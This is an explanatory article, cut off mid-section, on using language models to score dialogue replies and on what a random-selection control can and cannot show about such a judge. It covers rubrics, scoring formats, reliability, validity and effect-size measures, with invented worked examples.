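# Language models as judges of dialogue responses, and what a random-selection control shows about them

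## How a language model scores a dialogue response

A dialogue system is a program that produces the next reply in a conversation, such as a chatbot, a customer-service agent or a game character. Researchers increasingly evaluate these replies by having a large language model score them against written criteria. The scoring model, together with its prompt, criteria and settings, is called the judge. The criteria and the descriptions of each score make up the rubric.

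A judge itself needs checking, and one way to do this is with a random-selection control. The researcher adds an arm to the evaluation in which a program picks replies at random, either from other conversations (cross-dialogue random responses) or from several candidates for the same conversation (same-context random candidates). The same judge scores these replies and the system's. If the random arm scores clearly lower, some researchers take this as proof that the judge can tell good replies from bad.

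### From word overlap to judges

For each judgement, the language model receives the conversation so far and one generated reply. Judging the reply is difficult because most conversations can continue in many acceptable ways. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of two friends deciding what to do tonight. One suggests a movie. In the recorded conversation, the other refuses and wants to do something active. A model's reply instead accepts and mentions a new film about Turing. Both replies are sensible, though they have no words in common.

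The measures then in use failed for this reason. BLEU, borrowed from machine translation, counts how many of a reply's short word sequences (usually one to four words long) also occur in a reference reply, combines the proportions for each length, and lowers the score if the reply is too short. The film reply scores 0. On a sample of Twitter conversations, the best of the word-overlap measures had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. On technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of them had a correlation distinguishable from zero. When the human raters were split at random into two groups, the two groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the measures' low correlations.

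*A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (2017) concluded that a measure should assess whether a reply suits its context rather than how close it is to one human reply. An early attempt was ADEM, a neural network trained on human ratings to predict scores. In *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (2017), its scores tracked human judgement far better than word overlap did, but people had to collect the ratings before it could be trained.

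In 2023 general-purpose language models made that step unnecessary. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) prompted ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 100, or for one to five stars. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) added written evaluation steps and a form for the model to fill in. On Topical-Chat, a set of human-rated dialogue replies, its GPT-4 judge reached an average rank correlation of 0.59 with the human ratings, against 0.26 for BLEU and 0.42 for the best earlier learned measure. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge". On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on which of two answers was better in 85% of cases, and the experts agreed with one another in 81%, leaving out ties. With ties counted, both figures drop to roughly two thirds.

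*PHASE-Tree* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of role-playing characters who change over a long story, dropped BLEU and the related measure ROUGE because such stories allow many equally valid continuations with different wording. *Emotion-Aware and Context-Grounded Dialogue Agents for Personalized Video Game Interactions* (Adjeisah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still compares systems by ROUGE in its main results, but also uses a judge.

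### One scoring call, step by step

Adjeisah and colleagues built a game companion called ChatNPC and published their judge's full prompt, which makes it a convenient specimen.

A program first builds the judge's prompt by pasting text into a template. In ChatNPC, the prompt contains what the player said, the current state of the game, a description of the companion's role, and the companion's reply. It does not reveal which system wrote the reply. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, also gives its judge an anonymised transcript. When Zheng and colleagues split a two-turn conversation over two prompts, the judge had trouble locating the system's earlier answer. Showing the whole conversation in one prompt largely fixed this.

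ChatNPC's rubric runs from 1 to 10 in five bands. The lowest is for replies that ignore the player or contradict the game, and the highest is for replies that use the game state precisely, suit the player's emotion and stay in character. The prompt also sets the score for an ordinary acceptable reply at 5 or 6, because judges tend to give mostly high scores. Tang and colleagues collect two separate scores from 1 to 5. The first is for consistency with the character's profile. The judge may use only the profile text, so a line gets no credit for sounding like Chandler Bing from *Friends* unless the profile mentions the trait. The second is for coherence with the conversation, and its lowest score is for a reply that "reads as if inserted from a different conversation", which is close to a definition of a cross-dialogue random response.

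*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) tested how parts of the judging prompt affect scoring, using a benchmark of general instructions rather than dialogue in particular. GPT-4o's scores correlated with human scores at 0.67 when the prompt included a rubric and a reference answer, 0.59 with only the reference answer, and 0.49 with neither. Describing only the lowest and highest scores in the rubric worked about as well as describing all five.

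Many prompts have the judge write some reasoning before the score. The order matters because a language model produces text from left to right, so only reasoning that comes before the score can affect it. ChatNPC's judge first identifies the player's emotion and the relevant facts of the game, then assesses the reply, and only then gives a score. A person can read this reasoning afterwards as a justification for the score, but it may not make the score much more accurate. Yamauchi and colleagues found practically the same correlation with and without reasoning when the judge had both a rubric and a reference. Reasoning clearly improved the correlation (0.49 against 0.42) only when both were missing.

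A judge's scores also depend on its temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At 0 the model always takes the most probable word. Tang and colleagues run their judge at 0. Adjeisah and colleagues use 0.5 and 0.7 and describe this as a way to make scores deterministic, but any temperature above 0 leaves the outcome partly to chance. Some randomness can help if the researcher averages several scores. In the Yamauchi experiments, the mean of five sampled scores correlated with human scores at 0.67, compared with 0.64 for a single score without sampling.

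The judge's output is text, so a program has to extract the number. The early ChatGPT work used a few simple rules for this. Current prompts specify the output format. ChatNPC's judge, for example, returns a structured record with separate fields for the sentiment, the assessment and the score. Some outputs still fail to parse, and the researcher has to decide what to do with them. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study of judges that accept or reject answers, counts every unreadable output as a rejection. Repeating the analysis without those outputs did not change the rankings of conditions. Any write-up should report how unreadable outputs were handled, because a weak system's odd replies may cause more of these failures than a strong system's replies.

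Finally, the program averages each system's scores over the test set. ChatNPC's evaluation computes the mean and standard deviation over 512 examples. When there are several criteria, the researcher can make one call per criterion or ask for all the scores at once. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) tried both. Separate calls use more compute, but they keep the judge's score on one criterion out of the prompt for the next.

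### A short rubric and one reply

The rubric below follows the pattern of the 2026 papers, with one column for the conversation and one for the profile.

| Score | Relevance (from the conversation only) | Persona consistency (from the profile only) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has nothing to do with the conversation | Contradicts the profile throughout |
| 2 | Picks up the topic but misreads the situation | Mostly at odds with the profile |
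| 3 | Possible as a next line, but vague | Neutral; almost anyone could say it |
| 4 | Responds to what was said, with something missing | Mostly fits the profile |
| 5 | Responds fully and specifically | Fits the profile, with no contradiction |

Suppose a system is playing Ines, a retired ferry captain who is blunt, uses few words and has no patience for fuss. A neighbour writes that last night's storm tore off half his roof and that he does not know where to start. The system replies: "Oh no, you poor thing!! Sending you the biggest hug! Maybe call your insurer?"

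The response scores 4 for relevance. It reacts to the news and offers a first step, but omits the urgent one, covering the hole. It scores 2 for persona consistency because only the practical suggestion at the end suits Ines. A reader could not identify either problem from the average score of 3.

Replacing the reply with one from another conversation, such as "Two tickets for the late showing, please," lowers relevance to 1 but raises persona consistency to 3, because the line is short and neutral. A random reply therefore scores badly on some criteria but not on others, depending on how the rubric is worded. Under Tang and colleagues' profile score, a flat reply that would suit any character gets a 1. In the rubric printed in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026), 1 means clearly inconsistent with the profile and 3 covers mixed or uncertain cases, so the same reply would probably score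 near the middle. Persona scores from two papers cannot be compared without reading the rubrics, even if both use a 1–5 scale.

### Pointwise, pairwise and reference-based scoring

The example above is pointwise scoring, in which the judge gives a single reply one score on a fixed scale. It needs only the conversation, the reply and a rubric, and the number of calls grows in proportion to the number of systems. It is weak at fine distinctions, since two replies of somewhat different quality often get the same integer. Zheng and colleagues also warn that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

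Some judges use a scale with fewer steps. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has its judge return 1 if an utterance is consistent with a persona description or an earlier utterance, and 0 otherwise. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, the judge answers one closed question per measure by choosing from fixed labels. Such questions are easier to define than the difference between a 3 and a 4, but they lose differences of degree.

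In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same conversation and names the better one or declares a tie. This suits small differences and doesn't require defining the points on a rating scale. However, it takes more calls than pointwise scoring. Comparing ten systems over 200 conversations takes 9,000 calls (45 pairs per conversation), or 18,000 if the researcher runs each pair in both orders, which is wise because order can sway the verdict. Pointwise scoring of the same replies takes 2,000. Pairwise verdicts also don't measure absolute quality, so the winning reply may still be bad. Pointwise scores can be converted into pairwise verdicts by picking the higher score, but a single pairwise verdict can't be converted into scores. When Zheng and colleagues converted GPT-4's pointwise scores on MT-Bench, the two formats agreed in at least 95% of the cases where neither gave a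 tie, though ties were frequent.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) used both formats. For each, it selected the judging method that agreed best with existing human judgements, then applied that method to new conversations about selling, consulting and motivational interviewing.

Reference-based scoring adds a reference answer to the judge's prompt. This helps a great deal when a question has a right answer. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20 with the default prompt and 3 times out of 20 with a reference. In dialogue, a reference can lead the judge to mark down a good reply for differing from it, as BLEU does. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) uses a scale from 0, for a response unrelated to the reference, to 4, for a perfect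 match. A judge that applied this scale strictly to the two friends would mark down the film reply for accepting when the human refused.

Tang and colleagues try to avoid this by telling the judge that the reference only illustrates the kind of moment, and by guaranteeing at least a 3 to a different but equally valid continuation. But a 5 still requires the same intent as the reference, so the film reply could not get one however good it was. Their coherence score therefore partly measures similarity to the script.

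### The probability-weighted score

An integer hides how close the decision was. Before a language model writes its next word or digit, it computes a probability for every candidate, and Liu and colleagues used these probabilities in G-Eval to get a finer score. They had noticed that judges return whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, and that one number, such as 3 on a five-point scale, often dominates. Their remedy is to weight each possible score k by its probability p(k) and add up:

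score = Σ k × p(k)

A judge might assign one reply probabilities of 0.2 for a score of 3, 0.7 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, which gives a weighted score of 0.6 + 2.8 + 0.5 = 3.9. For a second reply, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.6 and 0.35, which gives 0.15 + 2.4 + 1.75 = 4.3. At temperature 0, the judge would give both replies a 4, the most probable score, but the weighted scores rank the second reply higher.

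The model may give some probability to outputs that are not scores, and dividing the sum by the total probability of the valid scores corrects for this. If the valid scores held only 0.8 of the probability in the first example, in the same proportions, the raw sum would be 3.12, and dividing by 0.8 would give 3.9 again. If the judge writes reasoning before the score, the score probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to write. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the judge output only the rating and reading the probabilities at that position.

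Some commercial models do not disclose these probabilities. For GPT-4, G-Eval sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used their frequencies instead. For example, four 3s, fourteen 4s and two 5s average to 3.9. The standard error of that average is about 0.12, which is small enough to distinguish 3.9 from 4.3 reasonably well but too large to reliably distinguish 3.9 from 4.0.

Weighting improves agreement with people by varying amounts. On news summaries, it raised the average rank correlation from 0.35 to 0.40 for the GPT-3.5 judge, but only from 0.50 to 0.51 for the GPT-4 judge. Girrbach and colleagues also tested a simpler variant, in which the judge answers whether a response is good and the probability of "yes" serves as the score. This score ordered pairs of responses well, but it matched graded ratings poorly because most of its values were close to 0 or 1.

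### Reliability, kappa, validity and discriminative power

Reliability is how consistently a judge scores the same reply when it scores it repeatedly. It takes little effort to measure but is easy to overrate, because a judge that gives every reply a 3 is perfectly reliable without distinguishing good replies from bad ones.

Agreement between two raters, whether two people or a person and a judge, has a similar trap, because raters agree some of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

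κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, two annotators accepted or rejected the same answers and agreed on 85% of them, with a kappa of 0.69. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 51%. If both annotators had accepted 90% of the answers, chance agreement would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.17. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each label was used. The judge that always answers 3 gets a kappa of 0 against any rater who uses more than one score.

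Validity is how far the scores reflect the quality they are meant to measure. A judge that rewards length will be consistent from run to run, and may even favour the better system if that system writes longer replies, but it doesn't measure relevance. Evidence of validity has to come from outside the judge, from human ratings, later outcomes, or cases where the right verdict is known. *SIT-Eval* (2026), which evaluates tutoring agents, takes the last approach and calibrates its judge on dialogues with known outcomes before using it on anything else.

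Discriminative power is how well the scores separate better replies from worse ones for a particular difference in quality. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two systems being compared were close in quality, and nearly always when one was much stronger. Scores that separate systems may still be poor at rating single replies. In the 2016 study of dialogue measures, Liu and colleagues found that scores based on word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words according to the words that appear near them) reliably distinguished simple baseline systems from the best systems of the day. The same scores correlated weakly with human ratings of individual replies on Twitter, and not at all on Ubuntu.

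## What a random-selection control can and cannot show

A random-selection control tests how well a judge can detect a single difference in quality. The size of that difference depends on what the researcher randomises, and "random baseline" can refer to any of three very different designs.

### Three places to put the randomness

The crudest design, the cross-dialogue random response, breaks the link between the reply and what the user wrote but leaves the sentence itself intact, so it is usually as fluent as any other reply. The easiest way to build this arm is to shuffle the system's own replies among the test conversations. Both arms then contain the same sentences and differ only in which conversation each sentence is paired with. A researcher can instead draw the replies from a separate collection, such as film subtitles, but then the arms also differ in author, length and style.

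Some systems write several candidate replies and select one. For these systems, the random arm takes one of the candidates at random. Every candidate answers the same message, so a random candidate is usually on topic and often good. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection gets 0.90 every time, and random choice gets 0.74 on average. With four candidates, the random arm also picks the same reply as the system in about a quarter of the conversations.

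A control can also randomize a step inside the system. Nonomura and Mori (2024), in *Who Speaks Next?*, had four language-model characters discuss a murder mystery. In the full system, a character who has just been asked a question speaks next. If the last speaker addressed nobody in particular, each character rates the importance of what they want to say from 0 to 9, and the one with the highest rating speaks. The random version shuffles the speaking order in every round. The same models still write the lines from the same character sheets, so the shuffling mainly harms the timing. In one random-order conversation, three characters in a row question Takeshi before he can answer.

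A researcher could randomise that system's memory in the same way, by giving each character five randomly chosen stored facts instead of the five most similar to the last remark. The characters' lines would still be fluent, but some would use facts irrelevant to the conversation.

| Design | What breaks | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-dialogue random response | The fit between reply and conversation | Fluency; also length, style and author if the program shuffles the system's own replies |
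| Same-context random candidate | The selection among candidates | Topic, fluency and usually most of the fit |
| Random speaker order | The timing of questions and answers | The models that write the lines and the character sheets |
| Random memory retrieval | The choice of facts behind a reply | Fluency and turn order |

### The argument in four premises

Suppose a user writes to a companion chatbot: "My sister's here on Saturday. I thought we'd take the early train to the coast and have lunch at the harbour. Want to come?" The chatbot answers, "Yes! Is she still off shellfish, or can we try the place by the pier?" A program then replaces this answer with a reply from another conversation, "The blue one fits, but the sleeves are too long." The judge gives the chatbot's reply a 5 for relevance and the substitute a 1. The average scores over a few hundred conversations show the same pattern,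 and the researcher concludes that the judge can tell good replies from bad.

The conclusion follows only if four things are true:

1. The random replies really are worse on the criterion.
2. A judge that tracks the criterion would give them lower scores.
3. Nothing else about the random replies, such as their length, topic words, fluency or source, explains the gap.
4. A judge that succeeds on this contrast also succeeds on the differences that the study is about.

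### Premise 1: the random replies are worse

The reply about the sleeves is clearly worse. But the program might instead have drawn "That sounds great!", which is a perfectly good answer to the invitation. It is less specific than the system's reply, and a fair judge would give it perhaps a 4. Such lines are common in casual conversation, so some of the replies labeled "random" in any cross-dialogue arm are acceptable.

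The problem is worse when the test conversations are similar. In a set of restaurant bookings, "For how many people?" fits almost any conversation that has reached that stage.

*Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection* (2020) shows how much an evaluation can depend on which random sample is drawn. It ranked dialogue systems by how well they picked the true reply from a list that also contained false ones. With false replies sampled at random, the ranking matched human judgement better than BLEU did. But when the researchers repeated the sampling to make 100 test sets, the quality of the evaluation varied strongly between sets. Their remedy was to choose false replies that resemble the true one but are wrong. An easier precaution for a random arm is to draw it several times and read a few dozen of the replies before trusting the label.

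In the same-context design, this premise is the weakest of the four. If the candidates in Landesberg's example had qualities of 0.70, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, even perfect selection would beat random choice by less than 0.01, so no judge could show a meaningful gap.

The premise that a randomly selected reply is worse also depends on the criterion. Shuffling makes replies less relevant but no less grammatical or polite, so a judge that gives shuffled replies lower politeness scores is scoring politeness incorrectly.

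### Premise 2: a good judge would give them lower scores

The rubric can make this premise false, even though it sounds true by definition. Under some persona rubrics, for example, a flat, neutral line scores roughly 3. If the system under test is mediocre at playing its character and also averages 3, there is no gap between the two scores.

The control is also less informative when a weak system's relevance score is already close to 1, the bottom of the scale, because random replies cannot score much lower.

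A faithful judge should also score the random replies by how well they fit, giving the sleeves reply a 1 and "That sounds great!" something like a 4. If every random reply gets a 1, including the ones that fit, the larger gap is a bad sign, because the judge must be responding to something other than relevance. The individual scores are therefore worth reading alongside the average.

### Premise 3: nothing else explains the gap

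Random replies may differ from the system's in many ways besides relevance. If they come from film subtitles, they are probably shorter than the system's replies and written by people rather than a language model. A judge that prefers long, machine-written text would then score the system's replies well above the random ones, even without assessing relevance.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) describes the general mechanism. When the way an item was produced determines both its label and its surface form, a rule that looks only at surface form can recover the label. In the paper's tests on five public sets of comparisons used to check judges, such rules reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Controlling one feature can also backfire. RewardBench, another of these sets, limited the better answers to the length of the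 worse ones, which made the shorter answer the right one in 59.7% of pairs. A random arm has the same structure, since "worse" there means only that a program picked the reply at random.

Shuffling the system's own replies removes much of this difficulty. A judge that scored replies without using the conversation would give each reply the same score wherever it appeared, so its averages for shuffled and unshuffled replies would be identical apart from chance variation between runs. Length, fluency and authorship alone therefore cannot explain a gap between the two averages.

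A judge that only counted the content words a reply shares with the user's message would pass the control easily, because replies from other conversations seldom mention trains, harbours or sisters. But it would rate "We took the early train to the coast on Saturday and lunch was cold" too highly, since that reply shares five content words with the invitation and doesn't answer it. It would also rate "Only if I can bring the dog" too low, since that reply answers the invitation well but shares no content words with it. An ordinary random arm contains few replies of either kind.

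One check is to run such crude rules on the same items. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges change their answers when the prompt changes, does this. On its relevance items, a rule that always picks the first answer is right exactly half the time, and a rule based on length is right 50.8% of the time. For a rule based on word overlap, the 95% interval runs from 47.8% to 60.0%, so a modest advantage over chance remains possible. In a dialogue study, if word overlap alone separates the random arm from the system's replies as well as the judge does, the control gives no reason to think the judge does more than measure word overlap. The researcher can then pick random replies that share as many words with the conversation as the system's reply does.

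A random response taken from another dialogue removes both the topic and the fit with the conversation, so it cannot separate their effects. Only a reply that keeps the topic but does not fit can do that. Separating two influences can change a conclusion considerably. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) re-examined the finding that language models give up correct answers under pressure from their peers. The usual prompts both name speakers and repeat a wrong answer. When a panel of experts asserted the wrong answer, the models abandoned 79.4% of their initially correct answers. They still abandoned 66.5% when the speakers were deleted and the repeated answer was kept, compared with 10.3% when they were simply asked to double-check. Most of the apparent social effect therefore came from the repeated text.

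Even when a judge prefers the right reply for the right reason, the gap may show up in the score for the wrong criterion. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges scored answers to general questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the scores had a rank correlation above 0.93. A judge whose scores overlap this much may give the sleeves reply a low score for persona consistency because it is irrelevant, although nothing in it is out of character. The random-selection control would then seem to validate a persona score that adds nothing to the relevance score.

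In the same-context design, the system's replies may also score higher because the judge selected them. Each selected reply would then outscore the average candidate by construction, even if the judge's scores had nothing to do with quality. The selector and the judge therefore need to be different, and preferably not two prompts for the same model.

### Premise 4: success carries over to smaller differences

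Suppose the study compares two versions of the companion. The older version answers the invitation with the question about shellfish. The newer one has lost the user's earlier remark that the sister is allergic, so it answers, "Yes! Shall we get a big plate of prawns at the pier?" Both replies are fluent, friendly and on topic, so a judge's ability to reject a random remark about sleeves is little evidence that it would catch the difference between them.

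*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) treats validity as a property of a declared comparison (a specific outcome, two specific prompts, a target population and a sampling plan) rather than of the scorer alone, because a judge may make different errors on the two sides. A judge that is right 90% of the time overall can still reverse a small difference between two systems if most of its errors favour one of them. The random arm gives no information about how errors divide between two real systems, since it isn't one of them.

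In Landesberg's data, a GPT-5 judge was almost perfect on pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful reply, but when it had to pick the best of four ordinary replies, it improved on random choice by only 21% as much as perfect selection would have.

### What a pass rules out

The control is useful because it catches gross faults, including some that other checks miss. For example, it immediately exposes a judge that gives every reply a 3. Such a judge is perfectly reliable and, as Chen and colleagues point out, would also pass every test of bias, since irrelevant changes never affect its score.

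Broken software is probably the more common case. A template may leave out the reply, so that the judge scores only the conversation. A parser may return a default score whenever it cannot read the judge's output. A sorting error may attach each of the system's replies to the wrong conversation, so that both arms are random and score about the same. All of these faults shrink or erase the gap between the arms while still producing plausible scores.

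A shuffled arm takes little extra work. With 200 conversations and pointwise scoring, it needs 200 more judging calls but no new replies or human ratings. Teams can rerun it whenever they change the prompt or the judge model. For a new language, or a specialised domain where qualified raters are scarce, it may be the only check available at the start.

A judge can pass a random-selection control on average and still ignore the reply much of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026, not the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues) kept the conversation and the rubric fixed and replaced a reply that satisfies the rubric with one that violates it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open judge, correctly reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. If its verdict stayed the same in all the others, a researcher who looked only at average acceptance rates would still see a large, statistically significant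 gap of almost 38 percentage points between the two kinds of reply.

A pass is much stronger evidence against random scoring than against topic detection, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, with cross-dialogue replies, 98 of 100 judges that track relevance would pass, as would 95 of 100 that only detect shared topic words and 3 of 100 that score at random. A pass then multiplies the odds that a judge tracks relevance rather than scores at random by 98/3, or about 33. It multiplies the odds that the judge tracks relevance rather than only detects topic words by 98/95, or about 1.03, which barely changes them.

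### Why a failure is ambiguous

With the same invented figures, a failure is strong evidence that something is wrong, because only 2 in 100 relevance-tracking judges fail. This holds as long as the random replies are worse. If the candidates were all for the same context and equally good, a perfect judge would fail as often as one that scores at random, so we could learn nothing about the judge from the failure.

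Passing a test with cross-dialogue replies is therefore little evidence that a judge is good, because those replies are so easy to reject, but failing it is strong evidence that the judge is bad. Same-context candidates offer few shortcuts, so passing with them is stronger evidence that the judge is good, provided it did not do the selecting. A failure with these candidates is hard to interpret.

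*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives three possible explanations for a failed prediction about a psychological test. The test may not measure the trait, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may not have tested the prediction properly. Similarly, if a judge does not rate randomly selected replies lower than the others, the judge may be weak, the random replies may not in fact be worse, or the procedure may be flawed, for example because it used too few conversations.

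In the murder-mystery experiment, all three are possible. Nonomura and Mori generated 50 conversations per condition, and a GPT-4 judge scored their coherence from 1 to 5. The coherence scores did not differ significantly between the full system and the random speaking order (p = 0.084), but the judge's ratings of cooperativeness and diversity did. Random selection can also score higher than a deliberate rule. Another version of the system, in which the character with the most important remark always speaks next, scored below the random order on coherence. In that version, a single character often took many turns in a row and repeated her questions, while the random order gave everyone a turn.

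Two other results suggest that the random order did harm the conversations. When GPT-4 checked the same conversations for listed errors, such as an ignored question or an unexplained change of topic, it found significantly more with the random order than with the full system. The human scores, which rewarded shared information and progress on the case, also clearly favoured the full system. The likeliest reason the coherence scores did not clearly show this harm is that the rubric did not cover it, rather than that the judge was too weak to notice it. The scale ran from "contradictory and illogical" to "consistent and logical", and a conversation in which Takeshi answers three turns late is neither contradictory nor illogical. This makes premise 2 the most doubtful. A p-value of 0.084 from 50 conversations is also compatible with a modest real difference.

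*Negative controls*, a paper on the method in epidemiology, warns that biases in opposite directions can cancel out, producing a null result that hides a real problem. For example, a judge that gives irrelevant replies lower scores but also rewards length could give short, relevant replies and long, irrelevant ones the same average score.

After a failed same-context test, researchers can change one thing and test whether the judge separates shuffled replies from real ones. If it does, the software works and the judge responds to the reply. People can then compare a sample of the selected and random candidates without knowing which is which. If they see no difference either, the failure is not evidence against the judge, and the selection step needs attention.

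### Negative and positive controls

A random arm can usefully be compared to a negative control, the part of a laboratory experiment in which no effect should appear, except that for the judge an effect should appear.

*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines an experimental control as a set of conditions that encodes an assumption based on prior knowledge. One of its examples is a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building a protective film. Samples given no compound should grow the film freely, and samples given an antibiotic known to prevent it completely should grow none. If either group behaves unexpectedly, the results for the new compounds are unreliable.

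The random arm serves as a negative control for the dialogue system, since it gives the score that a system gets without any skill at choosing replies. For the judge, it serves as a positive control, because it supplies a large effect, known in advance, that a working judge has to detect. It can show that the judge responds to a gross difference, but not that the judge reports no difference when there is none.

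Hunter and colleagues also discuss attention checks, perhaps the closest analogue to the random arm. These are survey questions with a known answer, such as a detail from the text the participant has just read. Researchers can exclude people who fail them, but they don't take a correct answer as proof that a participant's other answers are thoughtful.

A real negative control for the judge needs a comparison with no difference in quality. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative controls and how to use them* that, in epidemiology, the control comparison must lack the effect under study but have the same suspected sources of bias as the main comparison. For a judge, the two replies must be equally good but differ in the features that might mislead it. If the random replies in a study are shorter than the system's, the researcher can compare the system's reply to the shellfish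 question with an equally good but shorter one. If the judge rated those two differently, that would show that length contributes to the main result.

The second condition, that the control should share the bias of the main comparison, is easy to neglect. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% explained why this should hold. They also advise researchers to state beforehand what they will count as a null result. Their guidance favours the random arm on one point. Negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting errors that make real differences look smaller, as when a judge gives nearly everything a 4. Positive controls may work better for such errors.

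Chen and colleagues require a valid judge to pass two tests. It must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and change its verdict when a minimal edit alters that quality. They show mathematically that passing either test does not imply passing the other. They refuse to report the second result without the first, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would look highly sensitive. A random arm is a rough version of the second test, since it replaces the whole response instead of making a minimal edit.

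### Known-groups validity

Psychologists faced the same problem long before language models, because there is no definitive measure of a trait such as anxiety to check a questionnaire against. One of their methods is to give the test to two groups that ought to differ. Cronbach and Meehl cite Thurstone and Chave, who checked a scale of attitudes toward the church by comparing church members with people who did not attend. Attendance is only an indirect sign of attitude, but if the two groups had scored the same, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt.

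This is known-groups validity. A random-selection control is an instance of it in which the two groups are the system's replies and the random replies. *Development and initial psychometric assessment of the race-related attitudes and multiculturalism scale* describes the method as useful when no gold standard exists for comparison, which is the situation dialogue researchers are in.

Cronbach and Meehl add two cautions that also apply to a random-selection control. They expect only a coarse match between scores and groups, since some churchgoers are lukewarm and some people who stay at home are devout. Too close a match would suggest that the scale measures attendance. Similarly, a random arm contains some replies that fit, so a judge that separates the arms perfectly may be detecting where the replies came from rather than whether they fit. They also insist that, even after finding a statistically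 significant difference, the researcher must state how valid the test is and for which inference. Varied predictions count for more than several similar ones, and repeating the control with five collections of dialogue tests much the same prediction each time.

*Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement* uses a more demanding version of the method to test a scale for how much care hospital patients need. The researchers predicted that patients on a mixed medical and stroke ward would need more basic care than those on a cardiac ward, and that two stroke wards with similar patients would not differ. A dialogue study can do the same with little extra work by adding a second set of replies from the same system, generated with the same settings. The judge should score the random replies below both sets, and its scores for the two sets should not differ.

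## Measuring the gap between selected and random responses

Knowing that a judge scores random replies lower than a system's replies is of little use without knowing the size of the gap. Researchers can express the gap as a mean difference in points, as a standardised effect size, or as an AUC, which is the chance that a system reply scores higher than a random reply. Each measure leaves out information that another provides, so it helps to compute all three on the same scores.

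### An invented example

Suppose a system selects each reply from several candidates. A judge then scores three sets of replies on a scale of 1 to 5: the selected replies, a cross-dialogue random arm, and a same-context random arm. The figures in the table are invented.

| Score | Selected | Cross-dialogue random | Same-context random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
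| 3 | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | 25% |
| Mean | 4.05 | 1.60 | 3.95 |
| Standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

### Mean difference

The paired mean difference is the selected reply's score minus the random reply's score, averaged across conversations. It is 2.45 points for the cross-dialogue arm and 0.10 for the same-context arm.

The mean difference in score is the easiest figure to read because it is in the units of the rubric. But it counts the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which the rubric may not justify. It also doesn't show how the gap is spread over the conversations. With a mean difference of 0.10, the selected replies could score one point higher in 10% of conversations and the same in the rest. They could also score one point higher in 30% and one point lower in 20%, which would make the selector much less dependable.

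### Standardised effect size

Cohen's d divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation of the two arms, so studies with different scales can be compared. By convention, a d of 0.8 or more counts as large. Here d is 2.45 / 0.83 = 2.9 for the cross-dialogue arm and 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.12 for the same-context arm.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference look large. Peres (2025), in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, notes that a d of 0.8 may correspond to a clinically negligible difference in blood sugar if the people in the study vary little. Similarly, if a judge gives nearly every reply a 4, its scores have a small standard deviation, so a trivial gap in points can produce a large d. Some researchers instead divide by the standard deviation of the paired differences, which would give a d of about 2.1 for the cross-dialogue arm if the two scores in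 a conversation were uncorrelated. Researchers therefore have to report which standard deviation they used.

Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated skewed and unequal distributions and found that d still estimated the shift between means well. However, d does not measure differences in shape. They also found that converting d into a probability by assuming bell-shaped scores can be badly biased. In this example, the conversion gives 0.98 for the cross-dialogue arm, and counting the actual scores gives 0.96.

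### AUC with ties

On a five-point scale many pairs of replies get the same score, so the definition has to include ties:

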